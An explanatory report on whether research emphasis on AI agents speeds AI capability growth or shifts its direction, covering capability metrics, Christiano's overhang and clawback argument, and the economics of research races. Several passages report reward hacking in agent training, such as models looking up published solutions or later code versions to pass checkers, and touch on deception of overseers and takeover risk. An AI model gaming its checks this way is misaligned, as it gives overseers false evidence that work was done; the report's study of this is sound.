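# Does Emphasis on Agentic AI Research Change How Fast, and in What Direction, AI Capabilities Grow?

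## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Agentic AI systems, or agents, are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using a web browser, and reacting to the results. In the chatbots that became popular in 2022 and 2023, a language model mostly just wrote replies to requests that a person typed. Since about 2023, AI companies, universities and governments have put a growing share of their effort into agents. This effort may make AI capabilities grow faster. It may also speed up some capabilities while slowing others, or bring forward by a year or two advances that would have happened anyway.

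Suppose a laboratory moves two hundred researchers, and the chips they use, from improving a chat assistant to building agents. (A funder can cause a similar shift with a grant programme, and a conference with a prize.) Two years later, the laboratory's models are better at nearly everything. We need to separate two questions: what changed over the two years, and how much of the change the emphasis on agents caused. There is plenty of data on the first. Answering the second means comparing these models with the ones the laboratory would have had if the researchers had stayed where they were. That alternative is called the counterfactual, and nobody can test its models.

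"Emphasis" means a shift of researchers, money, computing power or prestige towards one line of research. "Pace" is how fast a stated measure of capability rises, and "direction" is which capabilities rise faster than others.

### Agents, scaffolds and training

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone enters 29 February. A model that answers once receives the complaint and perhaps some pasted code, writes a corrected version and stops, so a fault in another file goes undetected. An agent given the same complaint searches the project for the code that handles dates, opens two files, writes a test that reproduces the crash, changes a line and runs all the tests. The crash is gone, but a test for leap-year birthdays now fails. The agent reads the error message, undoes half of its change, tries again and stops when every test passes. Both systems could use the same language model,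 but the agent also has a loop in which it acts, looks at the result and chooses the next action.

Researchers disagree about which AI systems count as agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions: OpenAI emphasizes finishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and use of tools. A bigger problem for this report's question is that "more agentic" can describe four different changes, as Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*: a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer task, or access to an environment where actions have larger consequences. Each can happen without the others. For example, a company can make its product more agentic by connecting last year's model to a payment system, without changing the model.

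The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. A language model only produces text, so when it outputs a request to run tests, the harness has to run them and return the output. Zhu and Cai write that a harness sets, at minimum, the model's standing instructions, its available actions, the format of results, what happens when the text outgrows the model's reading window, and when to stop. *HARBOR* (2026), a paper on agents for robot training, repeats a common view that a harness doesn't make the model smarter but places it in a closed working loop. SWE-agent, an early bug-fixing agent, gave a model special commands for searching, editing and testing a code project, and Zhu and Cai treat it as direct evidence that the interface changes what a model achieves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which minor harness changes flipped the ranking of models,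 so an agent's score reflects both the model and its harness.

A scaffold operates while the model is in use and doesn't change the model's internal numbers, as training does. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses both methods, each with feedback from a proof checker. Training uses the checker's verdicts to update the model, while the scaffold returns a failed proof and its error messages to the model and prompts it to revise the proof.

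A training environment is a simulated workplace, program or game in which a model practises tasks and is graded automatically. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes a general-agent stage that starts with about 10,000 tool-use tasks across 1,000 synthetic environments. The developers remove tasks that the model already solves reliably and tasks that it never solves, since it can't learn from either kind. This filter and one other leave about 2,000 tasks. When an attempt ends, a program checks the state of the simulated server and awards 1 if it meets the task's criteria and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of what the model wrote about its own work.

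Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on marks of this kind. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and the training program makes the choices from successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate a solution. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that training on about 6,000 examples raised a small open model's score from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The most common failure in such training is reward hacking, where the model learns to satisfy the checker without doing the task. The method also requires a checker, which some tasks lack. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics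 but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This is a reason to expect agent training to affect the direction of progress, whether or not it changes the pace.

### Two yardsticks

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do timed tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. A task that took one expert an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable human times. A model in a scaffold then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or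 fails.

Short tasks mostly pass and long ones mostly fail, so METR fits a smooth falling curve to the results. The formula in METR's technical note on the method comes to this:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task. Each model has its own fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$. The time horizon is $h$, because the chance of success is one half when $t = h$, whatever the value of $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with $h = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$ would have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

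The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance of success on each task of that length. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

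The time horizon's most relevant limitation here is its choice of tasks. In a January note, METR (2026) observed that anything a program can grade automatically can also serve as a training environment, and that developers train heavily in such environments. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the measure tracks exactly what the laboratories are working on. A rise in the time horizon could therefore reflect broad or quite narrow progress, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone. Narrow progress is plausible because the January note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help somewhat.

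The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. Epoch AI, a research group, built it because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. An old model scores near zero on a new test, a new model scores near 100% on an old one, and the two may never have taken the same test at a useful difficulty. Schools face a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. If enough other pupils sat both exams, their results show how much harder one was, and the scores can be compared.

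Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$.

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

The fit estimates all of them at once from the table of known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (odd machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at 150 it should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point gain in ECI raises the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so raw benchmark gains are a poor measure of how fast capabilities grow. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

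The drawback is that the index assumes one number can describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, says this assumption is false and was made for simplicity. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very good in its own field. The average can therefore hide a change of direction. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are more useful for seeing such a change.

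### Four things an emphasis could do

Suppose an index stands at 100 and would rise by 10 points a year without any special emphasis. Half of it measures coding and half measures everything else. The numbers below are invented.

| Effect of the emphasis | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Lasting rise in pace | 100 | 115 | 130 | 160 |
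| One-time jump | 100 | 120 | 130 | 150 |
| Shift of timing, later given back | 100 | 115 | 130 | 140 |
| Change of direction: whole index | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Change of direction: coding half | 100 | 115 | 130 | 160 |
| Change of direction: other half | 100 | 105 | 110 | 120 |

On a graph, a lasting rise in pace is a line that bends upwards and stays steeper, so the gap to the old path keeps widening. A one-time jump is a step, after which the line runs parallel to the old path and above it. A shift of timing makes a bulge: the line climbs early, then flattens until the old path catches up. The usual name for the part lost again is clawback, and it happens when the push has used up easy improvements that someone would have found later. With a change of direction at unchanged overall pace, the line for the whole index stays put and the lines for its parts fan out around it. (Time-horizon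 graphs normally have a vertical axis on which each equal step is a doubling, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and a faster pace as a steeper one.)

After two years, the lasting rise, the jump and the shift of timing all give a value of 130. The coding half also reaches 130 in the case where only the direction changed, so anyone who measured coding alone would wrongly report a general acceleration. Much of the disagreement about agents arises because people have the two-year figures but are arguing about the four-year ones.

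Real curves are messier than these. A jump that takes several years looks like a lasting rise until it ends. The essay *METR Time Horizons* interprets the recent faster growth in horizons as such a jump. Its author expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power, because a share of spending cannot keep multiplying. The statistical tools are also crude. Ho and colleagues look for accelerations by fitting a single breakpoint where the slope changes, but Epoch AI's companion post, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual. The horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from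 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to see

Even if AI capabilities began to grow faster at about the time laboratories turned to agents, it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to agent research. In the same years, companies bought far more computing power, investors put in far more money, and developers released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

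These causes also affect one another. Some investors paid for chips because agents looked profitable, so part of the growth in computing power may itself be an effect of the emphasis. Subtracting all of that growth would therefore understate the effect of the emphasis, while subtracting none of it would overstate it. Reasoning models learned largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the same method used to train agents, so a laboratory with no interest in agents would probably have built much of the same technology. Better capabilities also increased the emphasis on agents, because better models made agents work, and working agents drew in researchers. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle it.

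Forecasts aren't accurate enough to show how fast capabilities would have grown without the emphasis on agents, so progress beyond an old forecast can't be treated as the effect of that emphasis. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a top time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the best model at the time of the forecast, and Cotra already thought the prediction looked much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra was well aware of the turn to agents when making the forecast, so the miss reflects forecasting error and measurement noise at least as much as any effect of the emphasis.

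Experiments provide better evidence about causes, but on a narrower question. *Agent Lightning* reports a 14.6-point gain based on comparing one model before and after training, so the training clearly produced the gain. The comparison doesn't show what the same people and chips would have achieved on something else, which a laboratory deciding where to put two hundred researchers also needs to consider.

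## The theoretical argument over whether a push now speeds progress or only moves it earlier

In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that speeding up agents would hasten powerful AI by less than it seemed to, because progress would then slow and some of the time gained would be lost. Christiano, who had led work on training language models at OpenAI, was running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. That team tested what agents could do, and he wanted it to publish more of its findings. He was responding to the worry that developers would use the findings to build better agents, and he also argued that better agents might be good for safety.

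### Overhang and clawback

Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger language models. Christiano argued that if they were investing only millions in making those models work as agents, and agents mattered a lot to what AI could do overall, there would be an overhang, meaning easy improvements left unused because few people had worked on them. In that case, a small amount of extra money could improve AI a great deal.

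He expected that money to come anyway, because investment would rise quickly as agents became more useful, and somebody would then make the easy improvements. Suppose a small team discovers in 2023 that an agent fixes far more bugs if it runs the tests before handing in its work. Without that team, a better-funded one makes the same discovery in 2025. The early discovery puts agents ahead for two years, but after that it gives them no advantage. Companies building products for one trade would also close some of the gap, since an agent for accountants needs a lot of work on ledgers and forms however good the general agent is.

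Christiano estimated that each day gained in 2023 by improving agents would mean losing about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. These figures are not based on a calculation.

His last premise was that time later is worth more than time now. He expected technical work on AI risk to grow enormously once systems became risky, because researchers could then study failures in systems much like the dangerous ones. He guessed that an extra day in that period would be worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. He thought the ratio was higher for policy, where one day in 2023 already seemed far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

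Let $c$ be the clawback and $v$ the value of a later day, with a present day counted as 1. Gaining one day now brings the end point forward by $1 - c$ days. It removes one day from the present and adds $c$ days to the later period, so

$$\text{net value} = -1 + c\,v$$

The formula treats time before powerful AI as good to have, because people can use it to prepare.

| Clawback $c$ | End point comes forward by | Net value, $v = 1$ | Net value, $v = 2$ | Net value, $v = 4$ |
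|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 days | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 days | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's central guesses, $c = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, cancel exactly, which fits his remark that he would feel ambivalent about speeding up agents even if they had no bearing on safety. His range runs from a clear loss to a clear gain. At a clawback of 0, no value of $v$ can make up for the lost day, while at 0.9, a later day needs to be worth only about 1.1 present days to make up for it.

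Only the clawback, $c$, concerns the pace of progress, while $v$ is a judgement about what people will do with the time. At $c = 0.5$, half of the acceleration is permanent, so even on Christiano's view a push for agents makes powerful AI arrive sooner. If $c$ were 1, the push would only move progress earlier, and if $c$ were 0, it would produce a permanent one-time jump. The pace would rise lastingly only if $c$ were negative, so that one day gained now grew into more than one day later.

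Christiano thought $v$ would not be much higher if AI systems do most of the research by then, because two effects cancel out. Each later day would contain more work, but a given amount of lost progress would also take fewer days to make up, so fewer days would come back.

In a footnote he added that clawback must average zero across all inputs to AI progress. For example, if progress had only two inputs, agent software and chips, each responsible for half of it today, moving both forward by one day would shift all of history by a day. The end point would arrive exactly one day earlier, so the total clawback would be zero. Agent software would contribute half a day of the shift, but if its clawback were 0.5, it would bring the end point forward by only a quarter of a day. Chips would have to account for the other three quarters of a day, which would make their clawback −0.5.

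So not every input can have an overhang. Christiano's explanation was that a field can expand easily later if it is thinly funded, but not if it is heavily funded. He put the overhang above zero for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power. By contrast, he expected buying up existing chips to give developers an immediate boost, followed by a slower period while they waited for TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to produce more.

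History offers little support for one kind of overhang, in which something outside a field pauses its steady progress and a burst of growth then brings it back towards the old trend. Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft.

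Heninger was testing whether better chips would pile up during a ban on AI development, whereas Christiano's argument involves no ban. The land speed record fits Christiano's argument fairly well, because few people spent money on record-breaking cars. Heninger thought someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the field had been more important. A reader replied to AI Impacts that AI may be unusual because its bottleneck may be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

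### Momentum, money and replaceable inventors

Early success can also attract money. If one agent sells well, investors may fund ten more companies, and two years later more people are looking for the harder improvements than would have been otherwise. On this view, the clawback for agents is negative.

Christiano answered the objection in a footnote. He thought theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI were both strong evidence against it, and he hadn't seen anyone make the case for it, though he granted that the issue wasn't simple. In his most detailed example, a larger research community trains GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more computers but worse ones. He argued that progress would have been harder after that, because further scaling would soon have become prohibitively expensive.

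This reply depends on money running short fairly soon. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. So three years after Christiano's post, the largest developers could still increase their spending. Momentum therefore remains possible, though the spending doesn't show that agents produced it.

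One commenter objected that people who build agents now are learning how to build them, and so will make faster use of stronger models when those arrive. But the commenter also pointed out that stronger models would help latecomers learn what works much faster, so the early starters' advantage might not last.

Christiano accepted that progress on agents would draw investment into AI as a whole, and he gave this as one reason he'd hesitate to speed up agents deliberately, even for safety. He had already argued about the size of such effects with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, which Habryka estimated had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment.

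Christiano thought this was far too high. He replied that people could say similar things about GPT-3, Google's decisions or the existence of OpenAI, and that all these causes together have to explain 100% of the variation in AI investment, "not 100000%". He also thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would soon have learned how good the models were. For him, the useful question was how much investment had moved earlier, and by how long.

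It turned out that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time until artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money was aimed directly at general intelligence and so counted three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and because there was some chance that the race between Google and Microsoft mattered far more. Even Habryka's upper estimate is under four months, though he called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date.

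Christiano also corrected his own argument about causes. The shares of variance due to independent causes add up to 100%, but the sizes of their effects don't. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because the movements partly cancel ($\sqrt{100} \times 10 = 100$). Many causes can therefore have large effects, so the fixed total of 100% doesn't rule out a large effect from agents.

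He also doubted that inventions like these depend on anyone in particular. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning. He thought Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to pursue a goal, was similar. Developers had come up with the same idea several times, and such tools became popular before they worked in practice.

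If someone else would have built Auto-GPT a month later, its inventor brought it forward by a month at most. In the arithmetic above, the clawback is 1, but the time gained is lost almost at once, when a day is still worth only 1, so the net value is zero. I trust this argument for single inventors, but it works much less well for a whole field, because rediscovery within weeks requires other people to be working on nearly the same thing. If most of them had been working on something else, the wait could have been much longer.

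### Publishing evaluations of agents

Christiano wanted evaluators to share their tasks, their results and what they had learned about agents' strengths and weaknesses. This could speed up developers, because people who had underestimated the models might invest more, and researchers who understood the limitations better might make more effective progress. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times larger than the harm from acceleration.

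He thought insiders would learn least, because people who work with language models every day already have a strong intuitive sense of what they can do, whereas a legislator or a safety researcher elsewhere depends on written results. The keenest developers were also already pushing hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so getting more people excited about AI would have less and less effect. He believed recent progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, with little help from detailed knowledge of what models could and couldn't do.

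These reasons are stronger against the research route than against the money route. Investors are outsiders too, and a published result that alarms a legislator may also persuade a fund manager to buy shares. Christiano thought most of the acceleration came through interest and investment, so for that part he had to rely on clawback.

Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, surveyed 47 people working on catastrophic risks from AI, of whom 30 answered. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to build benchmarks for agents, and told respondents that the work would probably shorten the time to superhuman AI but was worth it. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Cotra had chosen whom to survey, worked for a funder that many of them had reason to please, and disclosed being married to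 Christiano. The survey is decent evidence that few people in this circle wanted to stop the grants. It is weak evidence of how much acceleration to expect, since respondents could approve while expecting quite a lot.

Habryka leaned positive, but he would have opposed a $5 million run training frontier models on a large variety of game environments. He thought smaller fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably fine. Measuring agents was hard to separate from building them from the start, because a fair test requires a reasonably good agent to take it. Open Philanthropy ruled out proposals to build more capable agents, but one of its grants, $547,452 for a benchmark of office and software work, went to a project led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of a company building an open-source coding agent.

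Another commenter on Christiano's post feared that laboratories would compete for the best score, and proposed publishing only the best result on each task. The evaluations team replied that it had so far reported only how many agents completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. But METR now publishes a time horizon for each model, and developers and investors follow the results closely.

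Benchmarks have also become useful to developers as training material. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that demand for training was 10 to 20 times greater than for benchmarking. One interviewee thought the best people to design training tasks were probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used".

Christiano's point about insiders doesn't cover this, since a laboratory can know its model's weaknesses and still lack tasks to train on. But the direct saving is small. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a public set of 100 saves a developer perhaps $20,000 to $200,000. If published evaluations speed up developers much, it is probably because developers learn from them which tasks are worth building in the thousands.

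### What has become of the premises

The safety half of Christiano's argument assumed that people would build agents from steps that a person would understand and approve of. A language model would take each step, and human-designed software, called a scaffold, would join the steps together. Such an agent pursues a goal by guessing what a sensible person would do next. It isn't trained to maximise a measurable result, so it has little incentive to cheat. A good scaffold would also let a weaker model reach a given level of usefulness, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive their overseers.

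Habryka disagreed in the comments. He argued that breaking tasks into legible parts hardly improved performance at the time, and that the fastest path to agents was "more end-to-end training on complicated environments". By this he meant reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which shapes all of a model's steps according to the final result. He thought this was among the worst ways to build agents if the goal was to keep them under control. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make at most a marginal difference to agents' performance.

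Habryka was mostly right about the method. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier methods completed less than half the tasks in demanding benchmarks such as AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and that the underlying models had not been trained in the environments where the agents worked. They instead trained the agent directly in its target environment. Leading laboratories now do this at scale, and Barber and Denain describe such environments as central to how these laboratories train their models. The gain of 14.6 percentage points in *Agent Lightning* was also more than marginal.

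Christiano was more accurate about what agents would look like. He predicted that letting models reason at length and use tools would have a growing advantage over asking for an immediate answer. He also predicted that models trained end to end would still write superficially readable reasoning, split tasks into recognisable pieces and use tools made for people, all of which modern coding agents do.

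But readable steps provided less safety than he had hoped. His case depended on how the steps were produced. He had said legible agents could do without a measurable goal, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives them one. In 2023 he thought agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. A model may hack the reward by, for instance, searching for a published solution or looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Models have become better about this over the past year, but it remains a top concern.

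Christiano revised his post after Habryka's criticism to make clear that its safety section was about better scaffolding. He had traced the main worries about AI takeover to scaling up "black-box optimization", and the end-to-end agent training that followed is a form of that. By his own reasoning, most of the safety benefits he attributed to work on agents don't extend to such training.

The timing half of the argument doesn't depend on safety, and one of its premises, that money would arrive quickly once incentives rose, has held up well. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* counts more than 35 companies formed to sell training environments, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year.

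It's harder to say whether the easy gains are running out. Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale* uses OpenAI's charts of its first reasoning models to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning needs. On AIME, a mathematics competition exam, 100 times more training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more. Developers can make increases like that while this kind of training is a small part of their budget, but they can't repeat them for long afterwards. This is consistent with a new method giving large gains early and smaller ones later. The evidence is from one exam, though, and better training tasks might produce larger gains from the same compute.

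Ryan Greenblatt takes a different view in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), where he thinks better training environments are already "priced in" to the trend in AI progress. Steady trends come from a long series of advances, many of which seem enormous to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones. A company that moves staff to building environments also takes them from other work that was probably not much less useful. On this view, the emphasis has little effect on the pace of progress, either now or later.

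I find this argument persuasive for a company moving some of its staff. It is weaker for a whole industry changing course, because the work given up might have been much better or worse than the work that replaced it. Greenblatt did acknowledge that reinforcement learning and reasoning models had probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025.

The shift to training also makes Christiano's figure of 0.5 hard to reuse, because he was guessing about scaffolds, for which the clawback may well be higher. One commenter expected that for many tasks somebody would "hack together some scaffold monstrosity" that did the job passably long before a trained model did it properly. Most of the scaffold's lead disappears once the trained model arrives.

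Agent training, by contrast, uses a lot of computing power. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 of compute for each training task, which is more than most tasks cost to make. If that demand leads manufacturers to build more and better chips, more of the acceleration would last than Christiano's figure of 0.5 suggests, because part of the push would go into chips, for which he put clawback well below zero.

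## How incentives draw research effort towards agents

The loss from a push for agents depends on what people would otherwise have worked on. Ryan Greenblatt assumed that the other work was nearly as useful, which is reasonable when one company moves some of its staff. Economists have reasons to expect a worse outcome when a whole industry moves, because the field can end up with too many people on one problem even if each company makes a sensible choice.

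### Why researchers crowd into the same line

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* describes two forces that decide which workers inventors help most. The first is the market size effect: an invention for a large group of workers has more buyers. The price effect favours small groups, because the goods that scarce workers make are expensive, so an invention that helps make them earns more per unit. If buyers can easily replace one kind of good with another, scarcity hardly raises prices, and inventors follow the larger market.

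Software developers are numerous and expensive to employ, and in Acemoglu's theory both facts should draw invention towards tools for writing code. The theory applies only loosely, since the inventions it describes make workers more productive, while an agent may replace them. A large market also doesn't guarantee that the effort is well used.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two ways in which competing firms choose projects badly: they race towards easy projects of lower value, and they take on difficult ones when they can keep more of the benefit. Patents and prizes may not correct this. Suppose a funder offers $10 million for a better coding agent. Whether the prize does any good depends on what the winners would have invented without it, which nobody can observe. A version of the abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) adds that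 such policies may do worse than leaving the market alone.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show in *On the Direction of Innovation* that crowding can occur even when inventors receive the full social value of their work. Suppose ten teams are racing to build the first agent that can do a company's bookkeeping. The result is worth 100, and there is a 90% chance that one of them succeeds. An eleventh team would raise the chance to 92%, adding 2 to the expected value to society. But if every team is equally likely to win, the eleventh expects 92/11, or about 8.4, for itself. Most of that comes from the other ten, whose expected winnings fall from 9 to about 8.4 each. If the eleventh team could instead take up a neglected project worth 5 to both itself and society, it would still join the race, leaving society 3 worse off than if it had chosen the neglected project.

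More teams will follow. Suppose there are 19 teams in total, enough neglected projects for all of them, and a chance of success that levels off at 95%.

| Teams in the race | Chance that one succeeds | Each racing team expects | Value from the race | Value from neglected projects | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| 11 | 92% | 8.4 | 92 | 40 | 132 |
| 19 | 95% | 5.0 | 95 | 0 | 95 |

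Teams keep having a reason to join until all 19 are in the race and each expects 5. Together they produce 95, the same as if each had taken a separate project worth 5. The bookkeeping agent was by far the best opportunity, but competition has eliminated its entire advantage. Hopenhayn and Squintani find the same result in their general model, where the total value of competitive research equals the value of putting everyone on the least valuable problem that anyone works on.

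The same crowding buys some speed. In the standard model of a research race, each team has a constant chance of success per unit of time, independently of the others. If each of $m$ teams succeeds at a rate $\lambda$, then

$$\text{expected wait} = \frac{1}{\lambda m}$$

If one team would need ten years on average to reach a result, ten teams would need one year. An eleventh team would bring the result forward by 33 days, and doubling the field from ten teams to twenty would bring it forward by six months. These figures overstate the gain, because competing teams often have to repeat the same intermediate steps in secret, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't usually double the speed. Strong incentives can therefore redirect a lot of effort while speeding up progress only a little.

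Hopenhayn and Squintani also explain why competitors solve the best problems too early. In one of their examples, two researchers can work on problems worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone solves a problem in one period with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. Over a single period, the expected value to society is the same whether both work on the valuable problem ($\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 1.5$) or they take one each ($\tfrac{3}{8} \times 4 = 1.5$). Over two periods, spreading out is slightly better for society, 2.55 against 2.50, because a valuable problem left unsolved in the first period can still be solved in the second. But with one researcher already on the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from starting on the lesser one, so both work on the valuable problem.

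In a simple version of the model, where researchers never change problems, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. The losses can be much larger when researchers do switch problems, because each time one team solves a problem, all the others working on it have to spend resources starting on another.

It isn't obvious how much of this applies to AI. In the model, only the first team to succeed wins the prize, whereas several coding agents sell well at once. The model also assumes a fixed number of researchers, but successful agents attract new ones. Teams also learn from each other, so the eleventh team may add more than 2. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to their inventors. Their result also depends on duplicated effort. Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers lose nothing by switching projects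 and don't duplicate each other's work. Under those assumptions, it is best to put everyone on the most valuable project and then move them to the next. AI laboratories keep many of their training methods secret, which makes duplication likely, but staff who change employers take some of that knowledge with them.

### Revenue from coding agents

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that works on a customer's software. The investment firm InterCapital puts Claude Code's annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year) at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company as a whole took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. This fourteenfold rise gives competitors a strong reason to build agents too.

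*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that users of the company's business product who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while 11,900 customers passed $100,000. The two amounts can't be compared directly because the first is per person and the second is per customer, but they are consistent with coding bringing in much of the company's revenue.

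The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Leaving out Google, whose AI income is hard to separate from the rest of its business, he finds that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. A change in market share may explain this apparent acceleration, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold.

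Suppose one company's revenue starts at 100 and triples every year, while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 110 to 400, then 1,900, then 12,700. It grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. This is why Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast once it had most of the market.

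Revenue can also move separately from capability because prices change. According to the filing, a task costs customers 40% less with the model Claude Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 5. At that price, Anthropic has to sell two thirds more tasks to earn the same revenue. Rapid revenue growth shows that agents are useful enough for people to buy, and that companies have a reason to work on them. Sales figures don't show how much of that usefulness came from agent research and how much came from better models in general.

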